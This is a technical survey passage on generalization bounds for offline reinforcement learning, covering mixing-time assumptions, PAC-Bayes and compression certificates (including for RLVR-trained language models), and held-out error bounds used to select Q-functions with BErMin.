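The regressor must also be able to represent the backup. Suppose the patient's backup is 1 in the active state and 0 in the inactive state, but the regressor can only output a single number. Its best choice is 0.5. The remaining errors of $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ depend on the state, so they persist as long as the state does. They contribute 0.0079 to the excess risk instead of 0.0004, the full factor of 19. *Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) cites a 2020 lower bound by Nagaraj and co-authors showing that the loss is unavoidable in some problems of this kind, even for linear regression.

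The martingale property does not help with BErMin's held-out score. The score averages $(Q_m - \hat f_m)^2$, which is a function of the state and action, so consecutive terms are as similar as the states are. Zitovsky and colleagues describe an 80/20 split by trajectory, which would leave only six mobile-health episodes for validation. Counting each episode as one observation gives a margin of error of 0.55 for a score between 0 and 1.

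### How much data the better theorems need

Ziemann and Tu turn the martingale argument into a theorem for least squares. In the most favourable case, the expected excess risk from a trajectory of $T$ steps is at most

$$8M + r^2 + B^2 N \exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{8\,C\,\|\Gamma\|^2}\right).$$

$M$ measures how well the functions in the class can fit the noise, and its usual upper bound is the same as for independent data. $B$ is the range of the functions, $r$ is an accuracy we can choose, and $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the relevant part of the class to about that accuracy. The dependence appears only in the last term, through the norm of a matrix $\Gamma$ that measures how strongly each step affects all later ones. Once $T$ reaches a length called the burn-in, this term is negligible and the bound is of the same order as for independent data.

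The proof first bounds the average squared error at the logged state-action pairs, which requires no mixing. It then shows that a function with a large error on new pairs must also have a noticeable error on the logged ones. This second step can fail if a function is wrong only in places that the trajectory happened to miss, so it needs some mixing and a condition called hypercontractivity:

$$\mathbb{E}[f^4] \le C\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f^2]\big)^2$$

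for differences $f$ between functions in the class. If $f$ is 1 in a state with probability 0.001 and 0 elsewhere, both expectations are 0.001, so $C$ must be at least 1,000. For finitely many states, $C$ is at most 1 divided by the probability of the rarest one. The minimum probability $\psi$ from the policy-loss bounds therefore reappears here, in the burn-in.

The theorem does not require stationarity or exponentially fast mixing. A corollary gives an explicit burn-in for smooth function classes. With $C = 3$, $\|\Gamma\|^2 = 10$ and a class of moderate complexity, the burn-in is about 700,000 steps, over a thousand times the size of the mobile-health log. With $C = 1{,}000$ it is about 4 billion steps, more than the 10 million transitions of an Atari training set. The corollary also assumes that the smoothness $\beta$ exceeds half the input dimension. With four inputs, the backup would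 need a smoothness above 2, but the kinks from the maximum over actions usually limit it to at most 1.

For a network with a fixed number of parameters, the logarithm of $N$ is at least of the order of that number, so the last term is small only if $T$ exceeds about $8C\|\Gamma\|^2$ times the number of parameters. With $C = 3$ and $\|\Gamma\|^2 = 10$ again, the standard DQN network, which has 1.7 million parameters, requires at least 400 million transitions.

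Two years later, Ziemann and colleagues showed that the class need not contain the backup if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, so a class of them must still contain the backup unless we replace least squares with a modified estimator. The theorem also requires stationary data.

It uses blocking, but combines it with Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's. For a quantity of variance $V$ and size at most $b$, the margin of error with blocks of length $k$ is

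$$2\sqrt{\frac{V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4\,b\,k\ln(1/\delta)}{3n},$$

where $V$ already includes the correlations within a block. The block length multiplies only the second term, which shrinks faster. With $V = 0.01$, $b = 1$, $k = 10$ and 95% confidence, the two terms are 0.014 and 0.067 at $n = 600$, so the block length dominates. At $n = 60{,}000$ they are 0.0014 and 0.0007, and it hardly matters.

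Controlling a whole class of functions takes more data than controlling a single average. For linear regression with five features and blocks of length 10, the required sample size is about 800 if we set all unspecified and problem-dependent factors to 1, which is the most favourable value for the problem-dependent ones. The mobile-health log has fewer samples than even this. For classes of smooth functions, Ziemann and colleagues warn that the burn-in can grow exponentially with the dimension unless the smoothness grows too.

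### Deep networks and dependent data

The first theorems specifically for deep networks gave rates. *Excess risk bound for deep learning under weak dependence* (Kengne, 2023) gives a bound on the excess risk that shrinks at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ for very smooth targets, but more slowly than $n^{-1/6}$ for targets with four inputs and a smoothness of 1.

A later bound comes closer to a usable number. Kengne and Wade (2024), in *Robust deep learning from weakly dependent data*, replace $n$ with an explicit effective sample size. They assume that a mixing coefficient, a weaker relative of $\beta(k)$, is at most a constant times $e^{-ck^\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a mixing exponent and not the discount factor. Up to rounding, the effective sample size is then

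$$\frac{n}{(8n/c)^{1/(\gamma+1)}}.$$

With $c = \gamma = 1$, the effective sample size $m$ is 8 for 600 transitions and about 1,100 for the 10 million transitions in the Atari training set. The main term of the bound is at least $(\log m)^3\, m^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $s$ is the smoothness and $d$ the input dimension. With $s = 1$ and $d = 4$, this is 85 for the Atari training set, although the loss cannot exceed 1 when all values lie between 0 and 1. For 10 million independent observations it rises to about 167, because between these two sample sizes $(\log m)^3$ grows by a larger factor than $m^{-s/(s+d)}$ shrinks.

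The theorem also covers the wrong kind of regression for BErMin, because it requires a loss that grows at most linearly, such as the absolute error. Minimizing absolute error estimates the median of the targets, but BErMin needs the backup, which is their mean. If a target is 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the median is 9 and the backup is 5.4.

Deb and Mukherjee (2024), in *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning*, found that dependence may not change the rate for complex classes. They bound the largest gap between a function's sample average and its expected value. If the mixing coefficients shrink only like $k^{-1/2}$, so that their sum is infinite, the bound for functions of one variable with smoothness 1 is worse than for independent data. With four variables, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, the same as for independent data, because the class is large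 enough to make the rate that slow even without dependence. So for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, dependence may matter less than the complexity of the class, though this result concerns exponents and not constants.

The rate that Kohler and colleagues proved for networks trained by gradient descent requires the observations to be exponentially β-mixing and identically distributed. Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024), in *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression*, obtain the best possible rate for networks that read a sequence of inputs. The dimension in that rate is the dimension of one input times the length of the sequence. They assume that the noise is independent of the inputs, but Bellman targets violate this assumption. In the coin game, the noise under the true Q-function has a variance of 20.25 at S and 0 at W and L.

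*Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Mossa Ockegna, 2026) allows the inputs at test time to have a different distribution from those in training. This suits offline reinforcement learning, where a new policy visits states with different frequencies than the policy that collected the data. If no input is more than $R$ times as likely at test time as in training, the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most $R$. When the ratio of these likelihoods is unknown, one network estimates it and a second uses the estimates to reweight the regression. The theorems cover quantile regression and Huber regression, which penalizes large errors less than squared error does. They require identically distributed noise, and symmetric noise in the Huber case, so they don't cover even a gamble with unequal odds.

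| Result | Requirement on the data | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Ziemann and Tu | Backup in the class, hypercontractivity | Explicit burn-in if $C$ and $\Vert\Gamma\Vert$ are known, then the rate for independent data |
| Ziemann and colleagues | Stationary and β-mixing, class convex or containing the backup | Rate, with unspecified constants in the burn-in |
| Kengne and Wade | Stationary, known mixing constants | A number for large enough samples, but not for squared loss |
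| Deb and Mukherjee | Stationary, possibly slow mixing | Rate |
| Kohler and colleagues | Identically distributed, exponentially β-mixing | Rate |
| Kengne and Mossa Ockegna | Stationary training data, independent noise | Rate in terms of an effective number of observations |

### Unknown mixing times

The mixing constants in these theorems are as hard to determine as BErMin's forgetting time. Suppose a robot moves between two wings of a building with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. A log of 600 steps has a 94% chance of containing no such move. No estimator can then distinguish this log from that of a robot that mixes quickly within a single wing, although the true mixing time is about 7,000 steps. A game has the same problem if its later levels appear only once in thousands of attempts.

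With more data or more assumptions, estimation is possible. Researchers have studied it since at least 2015 for reversible chains, whose trajectories are statistically the same forwards and backwards. Most control problems are not reversible. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) covers a version of the spectral gap that does not require reversibility, and its use in bounds computed from data.

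*Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) pursues the same goal for PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a random choice among trained models. One such bound, in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), depends explicitly on the mixing time. Bounds of this type limit the risk or the generalization gap, so they would not directly provide BErMin's $b$ even if the mixing time were known.

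### Replay data, subsampling and resets

Many Atari logs are replay data, the transitions an agent stored while it was learning. The agent's policy changed as it learned, so early and late transitions have different distributions. This violates the stationarity most of the theorems assume. Zitovsky and colleagues also assume identically distributed state-action pairs, and their theory for the estimated Bellman error covers only infinite data.

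A changing policy does not change the backup, because the rewards and next states still depend only on the current state and action. The noise therefore keeps its martingale property, and the first half of Ziemann and Tu's proof still bounds the error at the logged pairs. The second half can fail. Suppose luck in the first few games determines which of two strategies an agent learns, and the agent keeps that strategy for the rest of training. Those games then influence every later one, so $\|\Gamma\|$ grows in proportion to the length of the log and the burn-in never ends.

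Drawing transitions at random from a long log does not make them independent either. If we keep a random 600 out of 2,400 consecutive steps of the patient's trajectory, the effective sample size for the share of active steps is about 109. Using 600 consecutive steps would give only 32, because they cover a shorter period, while using all 2,400 would give 126. Random selection can also put neighbouring transitions into both the training and the validation set, which makes the validation error too low. Splitting by whole trajectories, as Zitovsky and colleagues do, avoids this.

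Resets between episodes help more. If the starting states are drawn independently and the policy stays fixed, the episodes are independent, and we can count them without knowing a mixing time. Resets also limit $\|\Gamma\|^2$ to about 530 for episodes of 25 steps, regardless of how many episodes there are or how slowly the process mixes within them. We can then compute one of the unknowns in the burn-in, but with $C = 3$ and the same function class as before, the burn-in rises to about 270 million transitions, or 11 million episodes.

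Resets do not remove the dependence within an episode. If a game lasts 1,000 decisions, 10 million transitions come from only 10,000 independent games. Different episodes can also be dependent, for instance when the same patient contributes several or when the agent updates its policy after each game.

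## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds computed from a trained network

The bounds so far require us to assume how smooth the backup is before training. We can also train the network first and then use its weights to compute a certificate, an upper bound on the network's risk that holds with a stated probability. Certificates have improved greatly since 2017, and some are now within a few percentage points of the true error. Unless stated otherwise, we assume that examples are independent and losses lie between 0 and 1.

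### Why bounds over a whole class fail

The a priori bounds hold for every function that the network can represent. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that a bound may be no smaller even when it covers only the functions that training produces.

In a simplified version of their example, each input contains a weak signal that reveals its label, +1 or −1, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise. We train a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one step of gradient descent, which adds up the inputs multiplied by their labels. We can scale the signal and the noise so that the score for the correct label is about 3 on the training examples, with 1 from the signal and 2 from memorized noise. On a new example, the memorized noise contributes almost nothing on average, so the score is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the classifier is almost never wrong.

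Now we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels. The score becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, so the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. But the noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset was as likely as the original. For a typical dataset, therefore, some classifier that training could have produced has an error of 100% on that dataset and almost 0% on new data. Any bound on the largest gap between training error and true error, in either direction, must then be close to 1, even though every classifier in the class is nearly perfect on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a neural network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. The gap in this example is harmless because the true error is smaller than the training error, so the result rules out the standard two-sided argument but not every conceivable bound.

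### Counting bits

A certificate avoids this problem by treating functions unequally. For a single function fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between risk and training error by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For a list of functions, we can divide the failure probability $\delta$ among them as we like, as long as we do so before seeing the data. If function $h$ gets the share $P(h)\,\delta$ and the shares add up to at most $\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function on the list satisfies

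$$\text{risk}(h) \le \text{training error}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

One way to set the shares is to choose a code that describes each function as a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If $h$ takes $K$ bits, we can set $P(h) = 2^{-K}$, because these numbers never add up to more than 1. Then $\ln(1/P(h)) = K\ln 2$, which gives a compression bound. A network with a short description gets a small penalty, regardless of how many parameters it has or how we found it.

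A penalty of 0.1 requires about $\ln 2/(2 \times 0.1^2) \approx 35$ examples per bit, and a penalty of 0.01 requires about 3,500. The 10 million transitions of an Atari training set therefore allow about 290,000 bits for a penalty of 0.1, but only 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes, for 0.01. The standard DQN network has 1.7 million parameters. At 32 bits each, the penalty is 1.37, which is vacuous. Even if one bit per parameter were enough, the penalty would be 0.24.

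### From one network to a distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds apply the same idea to continuous weights. Before seeing the data, we choose a probability distribution $\mu$ over weights, called the prior. After training, we choose another distribution $\rho$, the posterior, for example by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The bound applies to the risk averaged over networks drawn from $\rho$. The proof has three steps.

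1. For any fixed weights, let $\Delta$ be the risk minus the training error. For any $\kappa > 0$, the expected value of $e^{\kappa\Delta}$ over datasets is at most $e^{\kappa^2/(8n)}$.
2. The prior does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds if we also average over weights drawn from $\mu$. By Markov's inequality, the average of $e^{\kappa\Delta}$ over $\mu$ is at most $e^{\kappa^2/(8n)}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
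3. For any function $g$ of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[g] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu) + \ln \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{g}]$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $\rho$ is from $\mu$. We apply this inequality to $g = \kappa\Delta$ and divide by $\kappa$.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{risk}] \le \mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{training error}] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\mu) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\kappa} + \frac{\kappa}{8n}.$$

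With the best $\kappa$, the last two terms add up to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL} + \ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$. We must choose $\kappa$ before seeing the data, but making the bound hold for many values of $\kappa$ at once adds only a small logarithmic term. If $\rho$ puts all its probability on one function $h$ from a list, the KL term is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and we recover the compression bound.

For Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL term is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. More noise therefore gives a smaller penalty, but the network must still work with that noise added. Certifying the DQN network to within 0.1 on 10 million transitions requires a KL term below 200,000, or 0.12 per weight. With a prior centred on the initial weights, the network would have to tolerate noise about twice the typical change in a weight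 during training.

### From handwritten digits to language models

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy started from a trained network and adjusted the centre and the noise of the posterior to minimize the bound. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for a modern kind of network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. María Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors obtained much smaller bounds in 2021 with priors trained on part of the data. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors restricted training to a random low-dimensional subspace, rounded the result to a few distinct values and counted the bits needed to encode it.

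Lotfi and co-authors extended compression bounds to the pre-training of language models in 2024. A second paper that year treated individual tokens as data points and handled the dependence between them with a martingale argument like the one for noise in the backup regression. Its bounds cover models with up to 70 billion parameters and apply to predictions in contexts that occur in the training data.

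*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these results next to its own. MNIST has 60,000 training images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs, have 50,000 each.

| Result | Data | Test error | Certified error | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST | about 2.5% | about 17% | Network with random weights |
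| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Network with random weights |
| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | Compressed network |
| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% | The trained network |
| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | not listed | about 58% | Compressed network |
| Bazinet and co-authors, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | The trained network |
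| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | The trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | The trained network |

Bazinet and co-authors certify a simpler substitute and add the rate at which the trained network disagrees with it.

### Removing penalties that have nothing to do with the function

Part of a PAC-Bayes penalty can depend on which weights we use to represent a function. If we multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function, but the KL term changes. For example, in a network with one hidden unit and a standard normal prior, weights of 10 and 0.1 contribute about 50 to the KL term through their size, while weights of 1 and 1 give the same function and contribute 1.

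Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, rescale the hidden units to make the KL term as small as possible. For the usual Gaussian priors, this problem is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors, so adjusting one unit at a time leads to the single best solution. They tested the method on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and 55,000 training images, and on a CIFAR-10 network with about 5.2 million parameters. The KL term typically fell to a quarter of its original value, which halved the bound and made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. But halving a bound that starts above 1 still leaves it above 0.5, whereas the MNIST networks misclassified only 2% to 4% of the test images.

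Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, return to bounds that hold for a whole class, but measure how far training moved the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, their main quantity is

$$\sum_{j} |v_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^{(0)}\|,$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights into hidden unit $j$, $w_j^{(0)}$ their initial values, and $v_j$ the weight from that unit to the output. Earlier bounds multiplied the overall size of the output weights by the overall distance moved. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden units with output weights of 0.01, and training moves the weights into only one unit, by a distance of 1. The older product is then 1, but the sum is 0.01.

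They trained networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 using 13,007 images, and airplanes from automobiles using 10,000. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 270 million parameters. With constants included, theirs was the only bound they compared that stayed below 1 in every setting. A bound just below 1 is still weak for a problem with two classes, because a coin flip is wrong only half the time. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, but it allows any bounded loss that does not change too quickly, including squared error for clipped values.

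### Certifying the representation

The bound of Göring and colleagues does not involve the weights at all. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the remaining part, they take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, find the most similar training images by these outputs, and predict the most common label among them. The bound adds up three measured rates, each with an allowance for sampling error:

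- how often this nearest-neighbour rule is wrong
- how often it disagrees with the network trained on four parts
- how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, which requires only unlabelled images

For a ResNet-50, a standard deep network for images, the rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling error bring the total to the 12.4% in the table. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, all three rates were high, so the bound was vacuous at 99.3%, although the test error was 37.1%.

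In another experiment, Göring and colleagues added noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. At one noise level, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, but the nearest-neighbour rule applied to its last hidden layer was still 84% accurate. This suggests that PAC-Bayes bounds are loose partly because the final layer tolerates noise poorly.

These bounds are tight because they use data held out of training. The images in the fifth part could also be used to certify the first network directly, without the nearest-neighbour rule. The rule is mainly useful for diagnosis, since it shows whether errors come from the representation or the final layer. The method covers classification, with regression left to future work.

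### Certificates for policies

In 2010, Mahdi Milani Fard and Joelle Pineau derived the first PAC-Bayes bounds for learning from a fixed log, for problems with finitely many states. They used the bounds to select models given a prior guess about the environment's dynamics or the values of actions. In their small test problems, the method benefited from informative guesses and ignored misleading ones. A 2011 bound by Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári limits value error in terms of Bellman error, but the sample size it requires grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is a factor of 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$.

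*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, bounds the return directly. It certifies policies trained by Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. Let $T$ be the number of trajectories, $H$ their length and $R$ the largest reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average return of a policy drawn from the posterior is at least its estimated return minus

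$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{S\,\tau_{\min}}{T}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{\ln 2}{2} + \mathrm{KL}\right)}, \qquad S = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{2h}.$$

Here $\tau_{\min}$ is a scaled version of the mixing time, about 59 for the patient whose mixing time was 14 steps. The estimated return uses importance weights because the posterior's policies differ from the policy that collected the trajectories. Clipping large weights can only bias the estimate downward, so the clipping itself doesn't invalidate the bound.

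The algorithm collected 100 new trajectories of 500 steps for each certificate, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If rewards are at most 1, the return is at most 99, and with a KL term of 10 the subtracted amount is 2.5 when $\tau_{\min} = 1$, 25 when $\tau_{\min} = 100$ and 80 when $\tau_{\min} = 1{,}000$. The paper plots its measured certificates as curves for four simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the certified return became informative within the first 100,000 of a million training steps and then moved closer to the measured return. When $\tau_{\min}$ was fixed at values between 1 and 1,000, larger values gave lower certificates, consistent with the formula.

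The proof assumes that a change at step $h$ affects only the rewards from step $h$ on, which can fail when returns are importance-weighted. An importance weight multiplies the return of the whole trajectory, so a different action at the last step can change the weight from 1 to 0 and cancel every earlier reward. For a single trajectory in the setting above, the proof then allows for a change of less than 0.01, but the real change can be close to 99. The argument is sound when all weights equal 1. The experiments also normalize the weights instead of clipping them, and they estimate the mixing time from correlations between rewards. If this estimate is too low, the certificate is too optimistic. The curves are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

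A hospital could not use this method as it stands, because each certificate requires new trajectories from a policy nearly the same as the one being certified. With an old log, clipping would make the certificate useless. In the earlier example of a coin-flipping behaviour policy, a 20-step trajectory that agrees with the target policy has a weight of about a million before clipping. Clipping the weight at 10 reduces the estimated return to about a hundred-thousandth of its true value.

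### Language models trained with verifiable rewards

In another branch of reinforcement learning, a language model answers questions and a program checks the answers. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compute generalization bounds for trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. They treat the original model as fixed and count only the bits needed to describe how training changes it.

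1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with a large adjustable update to the original model.
2. A student with a much smaller update learns to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. The update has 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in total.
3. They round these numbers to five levels and compress the result. This takes less than 2 bits per number, because some levels are much more common than others.

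The student's update is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training a teacher first doesn't weaken the bound, because the bound depends only on the student's final update, not on how it was found. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly by reinforcement learning, the certified accuracy was about 15 points lower on average.

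A language model also samples its words at random, so its accuracy on a question is an average over its possible answers. Zhu and colleagues express each answer as a fixed function of the question, the update and random noise whose distribution is the same for every update. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each possible update, as in the compression bound. They estimate accuracy from 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen training questions, and the bound allows for the error from this sampling. The last column of the table comes from their formula at 95% confidence.

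| Task | Training questions | Bits in the update | Measured minus certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

These differences of 6 to 11 points are relative to the compressed student, not the teacher. The certified accuracies exceed the original model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points, so the bounds show that the model learned something in training that carries over to new questions of the same kind. If the 4,096 questions had been held out of training, a similar calculation without any compression would give a difference of only 2.4 points.

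The theorem requires the original model to be independent of the training questions. Some questions come from public collections that are years older than Qwen3.5, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, so the original model may already have been trained on them. A program must also be able to grade any answer the model gives. It could not do so from a log of treatments, since the log contains no outcome for a treatment the patient did not receive.

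### What a certificate leaves out

Suppose we could train a backup regressor the same way, as an update of 3,400 to 8,000 bits to a network pre-trained on other data. With 10 million independent transitions and values between 0 and 1, its risk would exceed its training error by at most 0.011 to 0.017, depending on the size of the update. This is about the same as the smallest gap between candidates in the BErMin example, which is 0.015. But this bound is on the risk, which includes the noise floor, and BErMin needs a bound on the excess risk.

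We could still use the certified risk as $b$, because the excess risk is never larger than the risk. In the coin game, however, this selects the wrong candidate even if every regressor is perfect and every certificate exact. In that case, the held-out score equals the Bellman error and $b$ equals the average variance of the target, so the total is $0 + 10.125 = 10.125$ for the true Q-function and $4.5 + 1.62 = 6.12$ for the rival. These totals are the squared TD errors, so using the certified risk as $b$ would bring back the bias that the regression and the certificate were meant to remove.

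A bound on the generalization gap limits the excess risk only under an extra condition. Write $\hat R$ for the training error and $R$ for the risk. For a regressor $\hat f$ and the backup $\mathcal{B}Q$,

$$R(\hat f) - R(\mathcal{B}Q) = \big[R(\hat f) - \hat R(\hat f)\big] + \big[\hat R(\hat f) - \hat R(\mathcal{B}Q)\big] + \big[\hat R(\mathcal{B}Q) - R(\mathcal{B}Q)\big].$$

The certificate bounds the first bracket, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the third because the backup is a fixed function. The middle bracket is at most zero if the regressor fits the training targets at least as well as the true backup does. In the earlier example, the large network meets this condition because its training error of 0.70 is below the noise floor of 0.95. The small network does not, which is why its excess risk can be 25 times its gap.

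We can't tell which case applies without knowing the noise floor. Compression usually worsens the fit, which makes the small network's case more likely. A network that fits some of the noise meets the condition, but its gap includes the noise it has fitted. For the large network, that noise accounts for 0.25 of the total gap of 0.30. Peter Grünwald and Nishant Mehta derived PAC-Bayes bounds for the excess risk itself in 2019, but these contain the same unknown difference in training error.

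If transitions and rewards are deterministic, the squared TD error already equals the Bellman error, so we need neither the regressor nor the certificate. The noise floor is also zero in this case, so the certificate is a valid $b$. For a regressor that fits its training data perfectly, a sharper form of the bound shrinks like $1/n$ and gives 0.0002 to 0.0006 for the updates above.

The other restrictions are less serious for a backup regressor. We can clip its predictions and targets to keep the loss bounded. We can also handle random weights by averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. Because squared error is convex, the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the networks' risks. Dependence between transitions is harder to handle. If we count the 10,000 independent games of the earlier example instead of their 10 million transitions, a penalty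 of 0.1 allows only about 280 bits.

### Can a loose bound still rank models?

A bound that is far too high could still be useful for selection if it were lower for better models. Yiding Jiang and co-authors tested this in 2020 on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size, and trained every network to the same training loss. They compared how well over 40 measures, many of them taken from bounds, ranked the networks by generalization gap. Measures based on PAC-Bayes, which depend on how much noise the weights tolerate, were among the best. Several measures based on the size of the weights were negatively correlated with the gap.

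Later that year, Dziugaite and co-authors objected that an average over many comparisons can hide consistent failures. They changed one setting at a time and looked at the worst case for each measure. For every measure, they found some change of setting where its prediction was always in the wrong direction.

Michael Gastpar and co-authors proved in 2024 that when a network is large enough to fit any labels, no bound computed only from the training data and the trained network can be tight for all problems. For example, suppose a network fits its training data perfectly. On all other inputs, the true labels might agree with the network, or they might be coin flips. The error is near 0 in the first case and near 1/2 in the second, but the bound is the same in both because the training data and the network are the same. The bound must therefore be off by at least about 1/4 in one of them. The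 theorem does not exclude bounds that are tight under further assumptions about the problem, or bounds that use additional data.

Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis reported in 2025 that many measures are fragile. Small changes to training, such as a different learning rate, barely affect the network but can reverse whether a measure rises or falls as the amount of data grows. Their examples include path norms, the family that Lei and Xie's bound belongs to.

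The bounds of Göring and colleagues order the architectures correctly on all three image datasets, even when the bounds are more than 60 points too high. However, each dataset has only three or four architectures, and the bounds use errors measured on held-out images, so they are a different kind of evidence from a measure computed from weights.

Even a reliable ranking of this kind would not supply BErMin's $b$. These studies all compare networks trained on the same task, which is like comparing possible backup regressors for a single candidate, and held-out error already ranks those correctly. BErMin has to compare regressors for different candidates, each with its own targets and noise floor, and none of the studies tested whether a bound can do that.

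## What held-out data can bound

We can bound a backup regressor's risk without knowing anything about its architecture, which could be a deep convolutional network or a table of averages. We apply the regressor to transitions not used to train it and average its squared errors, just as we counted a classifier's mistakes on new photographs.

### From one regressor to a hundred

Suppose we have one regressor for each of $M$ candidates and $n$ independent held-out transitions, and that all losses lie between 0 and 1. We apply Hoeffding's inequality to each regressor with a failure probability of $\delta/M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every held-out risk is then within

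$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true risk. For 100 regressors, 2.5 million transitions and 95% confidence, this is about 0.0013. For a single regressor it would be 0.0009, so checking a hundred costs little.

The bound grows with the range of the loss. With rewards of up to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, Q-values can reach 100 and squared errors 10,000, so the margin of 0.0013 becomes about 13. A regressor that is typically off by 5 has a risk of about 25, but Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the risk is below 38.

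This is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half of the squared errors are 0 and the other half are 10,000. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use the observed variance $V$ of the losses instead. For losses between 0 and 1, the true risk exceeds the held-out risk by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2VL}{n}} + \frac{7L}{3(n-1)}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

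The proof starts from an older inequality with the true variance in place of $V$ and a last term of $L/(3n)$. The true standard deviation is unknown, but with high probability it exceeds the observed one by at most $\sqrt{2L/(n-1)}$. Substituting this bound adds at most $2L/(n-1)$, which combines with the last term to give the factor $7/3 = 2 + 1/3$.

If the errors of the regressor above are roughly normal, its squared errors have a standard deviation of about 35. The two terms are then 0.09 and 0.08 on the original scale, so the allowance falls from 13 to 0.17. The allowance falls less if the errors are rare but huge. A regressor that is off by 100 on one transition in a thousand and exact on the rest has an allowance of about 0.9.

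The second term does not depend on the variance, so it remains even for a nearly perfect regressor. Its value is 0.08, about 30 times 0.0025, the most lenient limit on the Bellman error that we found for this discount factor.

### Small logs and reused data

The next table shows how the allowances depend on the amount of validation data, again for 100 regressors, 95% confidence and losses between 0 and 1. The last column assumes that all observed losses are equal, which makes the empirical Bernstein allowance as small as possible.

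| Validation data | Hoeffding | Smallest empirical Bernstein allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million independent transitions | 0.0013 | 0.000008 |
| 2,500 independent games of 1,000 transitions | 0.041 | 0.008 |
| 150 independent transitions | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 6 independent episodes of 25 transitions | 0.83 | 3.9 |

The last two rows both describe the validation set of the mobile-health trial that Zitovsky and colleagues simulated. If we count its 150 transitions as independent, we get a usable but coarse bound. If we count only the six episodes as independent, Hoeffding's allowance covers most of the range of the loss, and the empirical Bernstein allowance is almost four times that range.

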